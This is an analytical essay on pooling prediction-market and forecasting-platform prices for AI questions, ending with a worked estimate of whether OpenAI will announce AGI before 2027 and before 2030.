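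More recent comparisons add little. Asterisk's analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket up to March 2026 found too few shared questions to compare them with Manifold or Metaculus. According to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), a paper that tests Polymarket on central-bank decisions in four economies seems unfavourable to prediction markets at first but less so on closer analysis. Unlike most AI questions, interest-rate decisions have a long history and expert forecasts to draw on.

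### Position caps

A cap on stakes prevents one wealthy trader from dominating a price, but it can also keep a longshot overpriced. In 2004, the Iowa Electronic Markets limited each person to $500. Suppose 100 enthusiasts each spend $500 on YES at 5¢. They buy a million contracts, and the NO side costs $950,000. Under the same cap, funding that side takes 1,900 sceptics, or 19 for every enthusiast. In general, a YES price of p requires (1 − p)/p capped sceptics for every capped enthusiast, so at 50¢ one is enough. Without the cap, a single fund could take the whole NO side.

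This is a reason to be cautious about low prices on PredictIt's AI questions. The site's 93% success rate in the 2024 election doesn't show that its low prices are accurate, because that measure treats a longshot at 5¢ the same as one at 1¢.

### Distant questions

The polls in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* had their biggest advantage at the start of long questions. This seems to favour Metaculus for distant AI events, although the long questions in that tournament lasted months, and the median question across its four seasons lasted 82 days.

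On a question about 2035, Metaculus forecasters don't have to tie up money, but they get little reward for effort. Someone who researches the question carefully today gets no score until it resolves, while an exchange trader with the same insight can profit within weeks by selling once others come to agree. Old Metaculus forecasts also continue to count until the forecasters update them, though with less weight.

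Some evidence suggests that active trading helps with longer questions. Asterisk found that higher volume went with better accuracy in markets lasting 90 days or more, but not in shorter ones. This doesn't show that busy exchanges beat Metaculus, or that the pattern holds over ten years. For distant questions, an analyst has reason to include both kinds of venue and little basis for favouring either.

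### Whether to include one venue of each kind

An analyst who has read one exchange may gain more from Metaculus or Manifold than from a second exchange, because a venue that works differently may make different mistakes. The table assumes a typical error of 5 percentage points for the first exchange and equal weight for both venues. The last column shows how inaccurate the second venue can be before adding it makes the estimate worse.

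| Correlation between the venues' errors | Typical error of the average if both are equally accurate | Largest error at which the second venue still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 0.7 | 4.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 0.5 | 4.3 points | 6.5 points |

If a second exchange has a correlation of 0.9 with the first and Metaculus has a correlation of 0.5, Metaculus adds much more than the second exchange, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Both correlations are assumptions, and the one for Metaculus may be well above 0.5 if its forecasters look up exchange prices.

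The football data show how little averaging can help when everyone has the same information. A trader who used either site's prices to bet on the other would have made a profit before fees, which suggests that the best estimate lay between the two. A regression also gave them nearly equal weights, 0.50 and 0.51, but its standard errors were above 0.7, so it could rule out almost no weighting. The sites' prices differed by only 3.4 points on average, so averaging them would have improved the Brier score only from about 0.2190 to 0.2185.

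The third season of the Good Judgment Project provides more encouraging evidence. In an order-book market, 535 traders also had to state a probability with every order. Across 113 questions, averaging the market price with an algorithmic combination of these probabilities was significantly more accurate than using the price alone. The same people supplied both, so the stated probabilities must have contained information that the price missed. They helped most when spreads were wide and the outcome was months away, as is typical of AI contracts. However, the stated probabilities alone did at least as well as the price, so the result supports adding forecasts to a price more strongly than it supports adding a price to forecasts.

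Play-money markets often cover a different question from real-money markets. In late 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket had markets on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026, while The Information reported that Manifold traders gave roughly even odds of AGI arising before or after 2036. Averaging those prices would be meaningless, even if the venues' errors were very different.

When the questions match, I would include at least one venue that isn't a real-money exchange. The analyst can also test the effect of treating the exchanges as a single source. Suppose two exchanges are at 9% and 11% and Metaculus is at 5%. The log-odds pool is 7.9% with equal weights and 7.1% if Metaculus gets half the weight and the exchanges share the other half. Without evidence about the correlations, equal weights are a reasonable main choice, and the analyst can publish the second result as a sensitivity check.

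## When to publish the disagreement instead of an average

An average of disagreeing quotes may not be the probability of any event, or it may hide a gap that would change a reader's decision. Before publishing only an average, the analyst should compare the quotes after costs, check how long the gap has lasted, compare the contracts' rules, and ask whether anyone would act differently on the low number than on the high one.

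### Four tests

The first step is to work out the band of probabilities consistent with each exchange's quote after spread, fees and lockup. Suppose two exchanges list the same AI question with a year to go, and charge the Kalshi and Polymarket fees used earlier. Exchange A pays interest, so its traders give up only 0.5% a year, and its bid and ask are 4¢ and 6¢. Exchange B pays none, so its traders give up 4%. If B's bid and ask are 8¢ and 10¢, the bands are 3.2–6.4% for A and 3.9–10.9% for B. These overlap, so the midpoints of 5% and 9% don't show that the two groups of traders disagree. If B's bid and ask are 14¢ and 16¢ instead, its band is 9.9–17.3%, which is entirely above A's, so costs can't explain the whole gap.

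Price steps also matter for very unlikely events. In the data Le used, Kalshi contracts trade between 1¢ and 99¢, while Gebele and Matthes report that Polymarket's 2024 presidential contract moved in steps of 0.1¢. Asks of 1¢ on Kalshi and 0.3¢ on Polymarket could therefore come from traders with the same belief.

The analyst should next check whether the gap has lasted. If two venues stand at 5% and 15% an hour after an announcement and at 13% and 14% the next day, one of them was slow to react, and the analyst should use the later quotes. If the bands fail to overlap in twelve of fourteen daily readings, the gap needs another explanation. Two weeks is a reasonable window for AI contracts, which may trade only every few days. The analyst should also confirm that someone has changed an order in that time, because an abandoned order book produces a steady gap too.

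The third test compares the resolution criteria. Gebele and Matthes identify three places where similar contracts differ: the source that decides the outcome, the cutoff time, and the rules for exceptions and disputes. For example, two contracts might ask which company has the best AI model at the end of the year, but one uses a leaderboard of users' votes and the other a set of exams. Timing can matter just as much. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026) distinguishes four times: when the event occurs, when evidence of it is published, when the venue first gives a result, and when winners can collect. If a model passes a test on 30 December and its developer publishes the result on 5 January, a contract that requires a pass by 31 December might pay while one that requires a published pass by then does not.

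A difference in rules explains a gap only if it is likely to matter. For two contracts A and B,

P(A) − P(B) = P(only A pays) − P(only B pays).

A ten-point gap therefore requires at least a 10% chance that the higher-priced contract pays and the other doesn't. Deadlines in different time zones would rarely create that large a chance, but different definitions of AGI could. The analyst should read the rules even when the prices agree, since two contracts on different events can both trade at 10%.

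The last test is whether the gap could change a decision. Suppose a company can spend $100,000 on preparations that would save it $2 million if the event happens. Spending is worthwhile if the probability is above 5%, so the company should prepare at either 8% or 14%, and the pooled value is enough. If the preparations cost $200,000, the threshold is 10%, and the company should prepare at 14% but not at 8%. An analyst who writes for the public doesn't know every reader's threshold, and so should show the range whenever a gap remains after the first two tests.

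### Averaging answers to different questions

Suppose one contract pays $1 if a company announces AGI by the end of 2027 and trades at 12¢. Another pays $1 if an AI system passes a set of tests by then and trades at 40¢. Taking the prices as probabilities, the chance that at least one event happens is between 40% and 52%, and the chance that both happen is between 0% and 12%. The average of the two prices, 26%, falls outside both ranges and matches neither event's own probability. 26¢ is the value of a bet that pays $1 if both events happen and 50¢ if only one does, which few readers would want to know.

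The average also tracks news poorly. If the announcement contract rises ten points and the test contract falls ten, the average stays at 26%. If the announcement contract closes early, the average jumps to 40% even though the test contract's price hasn't changed.

An average does make sense when the reader's question is ambiguous. If someone asks about "AGI" and is equally likely to mean either event, 26% is the right answer. Tammet and colleagues found in simulations that the linear pool is exact in this case. But the weights must then be the chances that the reader means each event, regardless of the venues' liquidity or accuracy. It is usually easier to ask the reader which event they mean.

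Sometimes one event implies the other. If OpenAI announces AGI before 2028, then some company has announced it, so a contract on OpenAI should never cost more than a contract on any company. If the OpenAI contract costs 13¢ and the any-company contract costs 9¢, at least one price is wrong, and the difference in definitions cannot explain the gap. Someone who buys YES on any company for 9¢ and NO on OpenAI for 87¢ pays 96¢ and receives at least $1, before fees. If the OpenAI contract instead cost 9¢ and the any-company contract 13¢, both prices could be right, and the four-point difference would be the chance that another company announces AGI and OpenAI doesn't.

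### How often venues list the same event

Gebele and Matthes provide the best evidence on how often contracts match. They collected 102,275 events from ten venues up to August 2025, excluding sports events and the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. There were billions of possible pairs, so they first narrowed the list to pairs from different venues that shared one of twenty subject categories and were open at overlapping times. They then converted each market's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and kept the 20 nearest neighbours of each. Finally, a language model read the descriptions and rules and judged whether two contracts would always resolve the same way, whether one implied the other, or neither.

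A person labelled 1,000 of the harder pairs to check the results. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Gebele and Matthes estimate that the rate of false matches is below 2%.

The 6% of events with a counterpart elsewhere had 6,709 links between equivalent contracts and 6,421 in which one contract implied the other but not the reverse. Almost half of the linked pairs therefore did not describe the same event. Linked events usually stayed open for several weeks, while the median event lasted just over a day. About 8% of Polymarket's markets had an equivalent on another venue, compared with 2% of Kalshi's.

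The method is probably less reliable for AI questions. Gebele and Matthes instructed the language model to assume standard conventions where a contract left out a detail. That works for "wins the election", but AGI has no standard definition, so the model could treat two vague contracts as equivalent even though their venues would judge the same evidence differently. Gebele and Matthes also compared the rules of matched contracts and, where they could, the outcomes. The only mismatch they found was the pair of New York temperature contracts with different weather stations, which both the person and the model had missed. Outcomes can't be compared for AGI contracts until they resolve.

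The average gap of 2–4% comes from the seven venues with usable price data and combines two groups of equivalent pairs. Many pairs offered a sure profit for nearly the whole time both contracts were open, usually with the same venue higher throughout. Many others almost never did, because fees absorbed the difference. A lasting gap is therefore weak evidence that two contracts have different rules, since such gaps are also common between contracts with the same rules.

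The 2–4% figure does not account for interest on locked-up money or trading fees on Polymarket's order book. At Polymarket's current rate for technology contracts, the fee for accepting an offer at 50¢ is 1.25¢, which would use up a good part of such a gap.

In the 2024 presidential election, Polymarket's contract paid when the media called the race for Trump, while Kalshi's paid on his inauguration. If he had won and died before the inauguration, only Polymarket's contract would have paid, so its price should have been slightly higher. Before election night, the gap averaged about 3¢ after costs and sometimes reached 7¢. If a winner had a 1% chance of not reaching the inauguration, a 60% chance of winning the call would mean a 59.4% chance of taking office, so the difference in rules would explain only 0.6 points of the gap.

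Gebele and Matthes argue that different beliefs can't explain the rest because information about the election was so widely shared. Their argument is convincing for the hours after the networks called the race, but before that, people who had read the same polls could still disagree about who would win.

### Three causes of a lasting gap

The right response depends on whether the gap comes from different events, barriers to trade or different beliefs.

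| Cause | Typical signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Different events | In a plausible scenario, only one contract pays; news moves one price but not the other | Publish separate estimates |
| Barriers to trade | The bands overlap; the gap shrinks as settlement approaches | Correct each quote, then pool |
| Different beliefs | The rules match, the bands don't overlap, and the gap lasts until strong evidence arrives | Pool, and show the range |

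A gap caused by lockup should narrow as settlement approaches. At 4% a year, lockup can explain a gap of up to four points a year before settlement, but only one point three months before. If a ten-point gap hasn't narrowed between those dates, lockup is not the main cause.

Legal barriers are harder to separate from beliefs. Kalshi mainly serves people in the United States, while Polymarket's users have been more international. If Americans were more optimistic about an American AI lab, the two groups would hold different beliefs, and the legal barrier would keep them from trading the difference away. Adjusting for fees or interest can't remove that gap. Once the analyst has corrected for measurable costs and confirmed that both markets cover the same event, it is safest to treat any remaining gap as a difference in belief, because the reader then sees both the pooled value and the quotes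 behind it. In the example with midpoints of 5% and 15%, A's band ends at 6.4% and B's begins at 9.9%, so at least 3.5 points remain.

### Experts who hold different models

Researchers who collect expert judgements have long disagreed about whether to combine them. In a 1996 editorial in the journal Climatic Change, the physicist David Keith argued that analysts may average experts' estimates of a quantity when the experts share a model, but should not average incompatible models. He also warned that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right.

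In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014), the engineer Granger Morgan prefers to display the range of judgements. He points out that if experts have very different models of how something works, the combined result may not represent anyone's judgement. Suppose one group of forecasters thinks current methods will soon produce AGI and gives it a 30% chance within a year, while another thinks it requires a discovery nobody has made and gives it 2%. A simple average is 16%, which neither group believes.

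Morgan chooses experts to cover every major school of thought, without trying to reflect how many people belong to each. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, which used expert judgements to assess river restoration, also treats large differences between judgements as potentially useful because they may reveal different schools of thought. It suggests testing how each judgement affects the assessment instead of combining them.

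This advice is hard to apply to prediction markets. An expert can explain the model behind a forecast, but a market price mixes the models of many traders. Two exchanges could both quote 16% while the traders on each were split between 30% and 2%, and publishing both quotes would not show that split. An analyst who wants to show the competing models has to find forecasters who explain their reasoning.

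There may also be little expertise to collect. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the paper on which Morgan partly based his talk, distinguishes topics that experts know enough about to make predictions from those they don't. Morgan is most doubtful of expert predictions when individual and social behaviour determines the outcome, as it would for a company's decision to announce AGI.

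The main argument for combining is that anyone who has to act must weigh the views somehow, and without a pooled number from the analyst, readers must do it themselves. In *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988), the decision analyst Ronald Howard considers a person who is unsure which probability they would assign if they knew more. For a single event, with no further information available, logical consistency requires them to use the mean of the possible values, not the median. If the two models of AGI are equally credible, that mean is the linear pool, 16%, while the log-odds pool is 8.6%. An analyst who normally uses the log-odds pool should therefore switch to the linear pool when the quotes come from rival models and exactly one of them is right.

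### When one number is enough

A company can spend $200,000 to save $2 million if the event happens. Its expected gain is $2 million × p − $200,000, which is linear in p, the probability of the event. The gain is −$160,000 at 2% and $400,000 at 30%, for an average of $120,000. The gain at the pooled probability of 16% is also $120,000, so the company loses nothing by using the pooled number.

The pooled number is misleading when the benefit depends on which model is right. Suppose the money would fund monitoring of university laboratories, which helps only if AGI requires a new discovery. The monitoring is useless if the optimists' model is right, and if the sceptics' model is right, the chance of AGI is only 2%. The expected saving is therefore ½ × 2% × $2 million, or $20,000, a tenth of the cost. Using the pooled 16% would still show a gain of $120,000.

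An average also hides the value of learning. In the earlier example of preparations that work under either model, suppose a study could establish which model is right before the company decides. The company would then spend the money only if the optimists were right. It would gain $400,000 half the time, or $200,000 on average, which is $80,000 more than it expects from deciding now. The study is therefore worth up to $80,000. If both groups had said 16%, finding out which was right would be worth nothing to the company. In a 2023 working paper, Manski similarly argues that public planners who treat uncertain predictions as certain fail to see the value of new research and of strategies that help society learn.

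Forecasts over several years also need the separate views. If the probabilities of 2% and 30% apply every year until AGI arrives, the chance of five years without it is 90% under the first model and 17% under the second, for an average of 54%. Using the average probability of 16% for every year gives 42% instead. Morgan warns against feeding combined judgements into a non-linear model in this way. Each year without AGI is also evidence for the sceptics' model. After one such year, its weight would rise from 50% to 58%, and the probability of AGI in the following year would fall from 16% to 14%. Howard makes the same point about nuclear power plants, where one failure can substantially raise the probability of a second because it suggests that the whole group is less safe than people thought.

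### Reporting formats

The shortest format is a pooled value with a range and the time of the quotes, such as "8.5% (three venues, 5% to 15%, 1 December, 18:00 UTC)". A table takes more space but lets readers redo the pooling with their own weights. The table below uses invented venues that all list the same event.

| Venue | Estimate | Band after costs | Weight | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange A | 5% | 3.2–6.4% | 1/3 | Pays interest |
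| Exchange B | 15% | 9.9–17.3% | 1/3 | No interest |
| Forecasting platform C | 8% | – | 1/3 | No money at stake |
| Exchange D | 30% | 5.9–53.3% | 0 | Thin: bid 10¢, ask 50¢ |
| Log-odds pool | 8.5% | – | – | Range 5% to 15% |

Exchange D is too thin to include in the pool, but listing it shows readers that the analyst didn't overlook it. A warning about this belongs beside the number, because people often copy a number without its footnotes. Bellwether uses the labels "stale" and "fragile", but a label that gives the reason, such as "no order has changed for nine days", is more useful.

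When contracts describe different events, the table should have a separate estimate for each definition and no combined row. The research group Epoch AI did something similar in a review of ten AGI and transformative AI forecasts. It pooled the five from explicit models separately from the five from people's judgement. The models gave a 27% chance by 2050, and the judgements gave 57%. A single average would have hidden that difference. The review used Metaculus's forecast from October 2022, so its figures are long out of date.

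However, Epoch AI split the forecasts by method, so each pool could still mix predictions of different events. Epoch AI warned that its sources defined AGI in different ways. For example, one group of forecasters had predicted when a system would pass an adversarial Turing test against a highly capable person with access to experts. Epoch AI also used a linear pool for the models and a log-odds pool for the judgements, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

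### Why the range is not a confidence interval

Readers may mistake "5% to 15%" for a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value 95% of the time, but the range between venues has no such guarantee. Take the true value to be the probability that someone with all the venues' information would give. If two venues' errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, the quotes fall on opposite sides of the true value half the time, so the range contains it only 50% of the time. Correlation makes this worse. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, the range contains the true value with probability

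½ − arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is 20% for a correlation of 0.8 and 14% for a correlation of 0.9.

The analyst should label the range "lowest and highest venue" because it doesn't behave like a confidence interval. Adding a venue can only widen the range or leave it unchanged, whereas more data usually narrows a confidence interval. Venues that follow each other can also all quote 10%, and the range then has zero width even though 10% may be badly wrong. Calculating a real confidence interval would require a record of how far pooled estimates on similar questions have missed, and too few AI questions have resolved to provide one.

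## One AI question worked from quotes to published estimate

Kalshi and Polymarket both list a contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027, and in June 2026 their prices were eight points apart. Both contracts trade lightly, so the example includes most of the difficulties of AI questions.

### The quotes and their units

| Date | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 11% to 15% (both venues) | 11% to 15% (both venues) |
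| Early April 2026 | 15% | – |
| About 3 June 2026 | – | 12% |
| About 17 June 2026 | 5% | 13% |

The late-2025 figures come from The Information. The April price comes from Solflare, which resells Kalshi's contracts, and the 3 June price comes from ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. On 17 June, Kalshi had an open interest of 121,700 and a 24-hour volume of 1,800. Polymarket had an open interest of 22,100 and a 24-hour volume of $130.

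Before using these figures as weights, the analyst has to check that they are in the same units. Kalshi's documentation defines open interest as a number of contracts, and the data service Dune also lists Kalshi's 24-hour volume in contracts. Polymarket's open interest can be compared with Kalshi's whether it is in contracts or dollars, because each pair of YES and NO contracts locks up one dollar.

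Polymarket's $130 is harder to interpret because it could be either the money traders paid or what Blockworks, a cryptocurrency data company, calls notional volume, which counts each contract as a dollar. A Polymarket affiliate quoted in Protos' *Polymarket volume misreported as data providers double-count trades, report* said Polymarket's site shows notional volume. If that is right, $130 means 130 contracts, not the 1,000 YES contracts that $130 would buy at 13¢ each.

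The trading record fits the lower number better. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, lists both sides of each trade on this contract up to about 11 June. Counting each matched pair once gives eleven trades in about six days, totaling 329 contracts. That averages about 55 contracts a day, so 130 would already be a busier day than average, and 1,000 would be three times the six-day total.

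### Comparing the rules

Both contracts depend on what OpenAI announces. Kalshi's pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and Solflare lists OpenAI as the source for the outcome. Polymarket's pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026, Eastern Time, that it has created AGI. Polymarket's main source is also official information from OpenAI, but its rules add that a consensus of credible reporting will be used.

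That addition is the most important difference. ClearMarket classifies the Polymarket contract as having several sources and no tie-break between them. The decision goes through UMA's Optimistic Oracle, the system that handles Polymarket's proposed outcomes and disputes. Suppose an OpenAI executive remarks in an interview that the company "basically has AGI", and newspapers report this as an announcement. If the company itself never issues a statement, Polymarket might pay YES while Kalshi keeps waiting for one.

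The rules could explain the whole gap only if there were at least an 8% chance that Polymarket pays and Kalshi doesn't. Polymarket's price implies only a 13% chance that it pays, so Kalshi would have to refuse payment in more than 60% of those cases. That is hard to believe, because both venues rely first on OpenAI's own statements. The analyst can therefore pool the quotes, but should note the difference in rules in case OpenAI says something ambiguous.

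### Checking for stale prices

Kalshi's price had just fallen to 5% when the two venues were eight points apart, so Polymarket's traders may not yet have reacted to whatever caused the drop.

A contract with a deadline should lose value as time passes without the event. Suppose Kalshi's 15% was right in early April, with 272 days left, and an announcement was equally likely on each remaining day. By 17 June, with 197 days left, the probability would have fallen to 1 − 0.85^(197/272), or 11%. Time alone therefore explains four of the ten points that Kalshi lost. The other six must have another cause, such as news, a change of opinion or a few large sales in a quiet market.

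Polymarket's order book was barely active in early June. Two accounts had posted the offers behind all eleven trades on Struct's list. One was selling YES at 13¢ and the other was selling NO at 88¢, which is equivalent to bidding 12¢ for YES. The traders who accepted these offers were fairly evenly divided, buying 147 contracts on an announcement and 182 against. Nothing suggests that 12–13¢ was the wrong price for this small group, but if the two accounts had left their offers unchanged for a few days, Polymarket's price would not have reflected any news that moved Kalshi's.

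The contract is small even for AI betting. Its total volume, to the nearest thousand, was $78,000 both on 3 June and about eight days later. By contrast, The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million.

An analyst who can wait should take daily readings for two weeks to see whether Polymarket's price falls as Kalshi's did. One who has to publish on 17 June cannot tell whether the gap will last and should show both prices.

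### Spread, fees and lockup

At 4% a year, the discount factor for the 197 days to the deadline is 0.979. At a price of 13¢, the no-trade band runs from 11.1% to 13.3%, so lockup alone can explain about two points of the eight-point gap.

Adding the spread and fees widens the Polymarket band to 9.7%–13.7%, given a bid of 12¢, an ask of 13¢ and the 0.04 fee rate that Polymarket charged on technology contracts at the time. Kalshi pays interest, so lockup hardly affects its 5¢ price. The two bands could overlap only if Kalshi's lowest YES ask were above about 9¢, and an ask that far above a 5¢ price would suggest an order book too thin to use.

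The gap also seems to offer a small profit. If YES was for sale on Kalshi at 5¢ and NO was still for sale on Polymarket at 88¢, the pair cost 93.8¢ with fees and would return $1 in December. That is a gain of 6.7% in six and a half months, or almost 13% a year, but it is only $62 on 1,000 pairs, which is little reward for opening accounts and moving money between two exchanges.

The difference in the rules makes the trade riskier. If Polymarket pays YES and Kalshi doesn't, the trader loses both bets, a total of $938. With interest at 4%, about a 4% chance of this is enough to remove the expected profit. The difference is therefore a good explanation for why arbitrageurs might leave an eight-point gap alone, though it explains the gap itself poorly.

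### Pooling the two prices

The estimate uses only two exchanges because no Manifold or Metaculus question with the same wording and deadline is available. The table shows their pooled probability under four sets of weights, counting Polymarket's volume as 130 contracts.

| Weights | Weight on Kalshi | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Logarithm of 24-hour volume | 61% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
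| Open interest | 85% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| 24-hour volume | 93% | 5.5% | 5.3% |

Changing the weights moves the estimate by up to 3.5 points, while changing the formula moves it by less than one. Weighting by volume almost removes Polymarket from the estimate, based on a single day when neither venue traded much. The result also depends heavily on the units. If the $130 is the amount traders paid at 13¢ per contract, Polymarket traded 1,000 contracts, and the volume-weighted linear pool rises from 5.5% to 7.9%. If the analyst then compares the venues in dollars instead, converting Kalshi's 1,800 contracts at 5¢ each, Polymarket has the higher volume and the pool rises to 9.7%.

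Equal weights and the log-odds pool give 8.1%. The next table shows how much other choices would change that figure.

| Change | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate both prices with Le's slopes for long-dated political contracts | 2.7% |
| Leave out Polymarket as stale | 5% |
| Lower Kalshi's price by one cent | 7.3% |
| Move Polymarket to the bottom of its lockup band | 7.5% |
| Raise Kalshi's price by one cent | 8.9% |
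| Leave out Kalshi as an overreaction | 13% |

Recalibrating the prices and leaving out a venue change the estimate most. Le's slopes for political markets reduce Kalshi's 5% to 0.6% and Polymarket's 13% to 11.4%, which combine to 2.7%. Nothing shows that these slopes suit an AI contract, so the 2.7% belongs in a sensitivity check. If the analyst instead uses Kalshi's slope for entertainment and leaves Polymarket's price unchanged, the estimate rises to 8.6%.

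A one-cent error in the Kalshi price matters more than the lockup correction. A cent is a fifth of the 5¢ price, so it is worth checking whether the quote is a last trade or a midpoint. The check matters less at Polymarket, where using the 12.5¢ midpoint of 12¢ and 13¢ instead of 13¢ changes the estimate from 8.1% to 8.0%.

Past outcomes are almost no help in choosing among these figures. Polymarket listed the same question with the same rules for 2025, and Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025* shows YES trading at 0.1¢ at the end. A year without an announcement would happen 95% of the time if the annual chance were 5%, and 70% of the time if it were 30%. The analyst therefore has no reliable base rate to push the estimate towards or away from, and leaves the extremizing factor at 1.

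### The sentence to publish

On 17 June, an analyst could have published this:

> Prediction markets give about an 8% chance that OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027, with Kalshi at 5% and a thinly traded Polymarket contract at 13% (17 June 2026).

The sentence gives 8%, not 8.1%, because a one-cent change at Kalshi moves the estimate by almost a percentage point. It includes both venues' prices because some readers would act on one price but not the other, such as a company that should prepare only if the probability is above 10%. The word "announce" is essential because without it readers would take the figure as the chance that AGI will exist.

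A note under the sentence can explain that the method uses equal weights in log odds with no recalibration. It should also mention that Kalshi's price had just fallen, that costs explain only part of the gap, and that Polymarket's rules allow for press reports while Kalshi's refer only to OpenAI.

### Two statements that tested the wording

The estimate was soon out of date. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that the company called it the beginning of the "AGI era". A YES holder could argue that an AGI era cannot begin without AGI, and a NO holder could reply that OpenAI described a period without saying it had created or attained AGI. Both contracts require an announcement about AGI itself, so the NO reading is closer to the text, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

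In November, many people thought OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the announcement. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, explains that a viral clip had cut short his answer to a different question. An interviewer had asked whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Altman replied that, as with AGI, nobody could point to a moment when it suddenly existed. He then said that OpenAI had "absolutely not" reached the point where AI improves itself without human supervision.

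Altman's answer suggests that OpenAI might never make the clear announcement that both contracts require. The company could instead talk about AGI more and more freely until the press treats it as achieved. If that happens, the mention of credible reporting in Polymarket's rules would matter much more, and the two venues could settle differently. An eight-point gap after September would therefore be better evidence of a difference in rules than the same gap was in June.

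An hour after a misleading interview clip spreads, the last trade may come from someone who believed it, and a six-hour average would include the same mistake. An analyst should wait until people have had time to check the full interview, then use the midpoint.

### The same announcement before 2030

Kalshi also lists contracts with later deadlines. In early April 2026, its prices were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. By mid-June, the price for before 2027 had dropped to 5%, but the price for before 2030 was 45%. The June prices imply a 5% chance in the rest of 2026 and then about 17% a year from 2027 through 2029. Traders seem to expect the announcement later than they did in April, but not to be more doubtful that it will come.

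Lockup makes the 2030 price much harder to interpret. With three and a half years to go, a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere and receives no interest from Kalshi has a no-trade band of 37% to 52%. For a trader who does receive interest and gives up only 0.5% a year, the band is 44% to 46%. But if that trader could instead invest in a stock fund with an expected return of 10%, the net cost is about 6.5% a year and the band is 31% to 56%. The June price for 2026 didn't have this problem because its deadline was only six months away.

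No other venue offers a close match. The nearest forecasts from Manifold and Metaculus are about AGI itself, from any developer, and use different dates. The last column of the table converts them to a deadline at the end of 2029 by assuming that, if AGI hasn't arrived yet, it has the same chance of arriving each year.

| Source | Event | Published forecast | Implied chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
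| Kalshi, June 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 45% before 2030 | 45% |
| Metaculus, undated | Anyone develops AGI | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 | 39% |
| Manifold, late 2025 | AGI arises | 50% before 2036 | 24% |

The Metaculus forecasts, which come from Longterm Wiki, are 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2031. Converting them to a chance before 2030 gives 39% if "by" means the end of each year and 45% if it means the start.

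The order of the three figures also shows that they can't describe the same event. If OpenAI could announce AGI only after someone had built it, the Kalshi probability should be the lowest of the three, but it is the highest. Different forecast dates may explain part of this, and so may lockup. But OpenAI could also announce AGI by its own definition before a system meets the stricter tests other forecasters have in mind. AGI could also arrive without OpenAI announcing anything if another company builds it first. According to The Information, two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite to do so.

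Suppose an analyst accepts the 39% chance that someone develops AGI before 2030. If OpenAI would announce AGI in half of those cases and in 10% of the cases where no one develops it, the chance of an announcement is 26%. If those shares are 90% and 30%, the chance is 53%. The shares are only assumptions, but none is absurd, and changing them moves the estimate by 27 points even though the analyst's view of AI progress stays the same.

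The choice of weights matters less. A linear pool of the three figures gives 36% with equal weights and stays between 31% and 40% if each source's weight is between 20% and 60%. That range is 9 points wide, while the lockup band for a Kalshi trader who earns no interest is 15 points wide. The three figures also refer to different events, so better weights would only make their average more precise.

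Expert surveys show the same sensitivity to wording. Longterm Wiki reports that question framing can shift experts' predicted dates for AGI by 15 years or more. It puts the expert consensus at a 50% chance between 2040 and 2050, at least nine years later than the Metaculus date. Some of that difference may reflect how the surveys asked the question rather than what the experts expect.

For the long-dated question, the analyst should therefore publish separate estimates:

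Kalshi traders give a 45% chance that OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030 (June 2026). Because their money is tied up for three and a half years, the price is compatible with beliefs from about 37% to 52%. On the separate question of when anyone will develop AGI, Metaculus forecasters give a 50% chance by 2031 (undated), while Manifold users gave a 50% chance before 2036 (late 2025).

A reader who cares about OpenAI's public claims, perhaps because a contract or investment depends on them, needs the first figure. Someone planning for the effects of the technology needs the other two, along with the definition of AGI used for each.
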